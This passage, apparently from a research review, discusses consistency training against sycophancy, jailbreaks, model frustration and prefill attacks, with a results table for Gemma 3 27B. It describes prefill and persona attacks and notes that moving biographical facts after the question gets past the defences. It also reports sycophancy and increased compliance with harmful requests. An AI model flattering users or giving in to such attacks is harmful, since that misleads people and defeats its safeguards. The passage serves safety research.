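In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured transfer by training Gemma 3 27B against one problem and testing it on others. Lower is better in every column. The sycophancy score is relative to the untrained model. Frustration is a 0–10 rating of the distress in the model's replies as a user keeps rejecting its answers. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "Yes, absolutely". The prefill score is the resulting rise in compliance with harmful requests.

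| Trained against | Sycophancy | Jailbreak success | Frustration | Prefill attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 | 52 points |
| Sycophancy | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 | 34 points |
| Jailbreaks (BCT) | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 | 34 points |
| Frustration (BCT) | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 | 40 points |

The sycophancy row uses a new method that matches activations in another part of the network. Training against jailbreaks more than halved sycophancy and nearly eliminated frustration, although the training included neither. But it didn't reduce jailbreaks, whereas Irpan and colleagues found a large improvement on the same model. The results may differ because the two teams used different jailbreaks and training set-ups. The table covers only one model and three training runs, so the pattern of transfer is still uncertain.

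Training against frustration made jailbreaks much more successful. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, when the right response to a harmful request is to refuse.

The changes a method covers can also depend on which quantity it keeps consistent. Training with BCT on prefill attacks eliminated their effect, but the methods that match activations on the prompt gave the model almost nothing to learn from. A language model reads from left to right, so words added to the reply can't affect its activations on the prompt, which are the same with or without the attack.

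### Does a wider set only move the boundary?

Critics can object that however many kinds of change the penalty covers, it guarantees nothing about the rest. Gautam and colleagues found such a gap when they studied an attack that places biographical facts about a historical figure before a question, which can lead a model to answer as that person. Training Gemma using BCT with facts about Hitler alone stopped it from adopting any of 43 other personas. But none of the consistency methods stopped the attack when the facts came after the question.

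A set of perturbations needn't contain every possible change to be useful, as long as it matches real changes better than a small ball does. The 43 personas and the success of graph defences trained on changed edges both support this. LAT's results on the 18 image attacks suggest that a well-chosen set can even help with changes that nobody listed. The evidence for the three extensions of VAT is much weaker, because better clean accuracy doesn't show that their perturbations resemble the changes a deployed model will encounter.

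How well a wider penalty works depends on who chooses the changes. Most users who mention a mistaken belief aren't trying to defeat the model, so covering the common ways of mentioning one should prevent most of the resulting errors. An attacker can keep altering a prompt until a change falls outside the set the penalty covers, and moving a few sentences to the end takes no skill. Widening the set therefore helps against attackers mainly if the uncovered changes are hard to find, which a fixed collection of jailbreaks can't measure.

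Besides creating trade-offs between perturbation types, widening the penalty makes it more likely to cover changes that should alter the response, such as a different date of birth. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) offers a partial remedy by requiring less of the response to stay the same. Suppose a model picks a certain wrong answer in 5% of its responses to a plain question and in 40% when the user hints at that answer. The method uses reinforcement learning to bring the 40% rate closer to 5%, and leaves the rest of the response free to change. Someone still has to decide which behaviour should stay constant, and the rate on the plain question has to be a good target.
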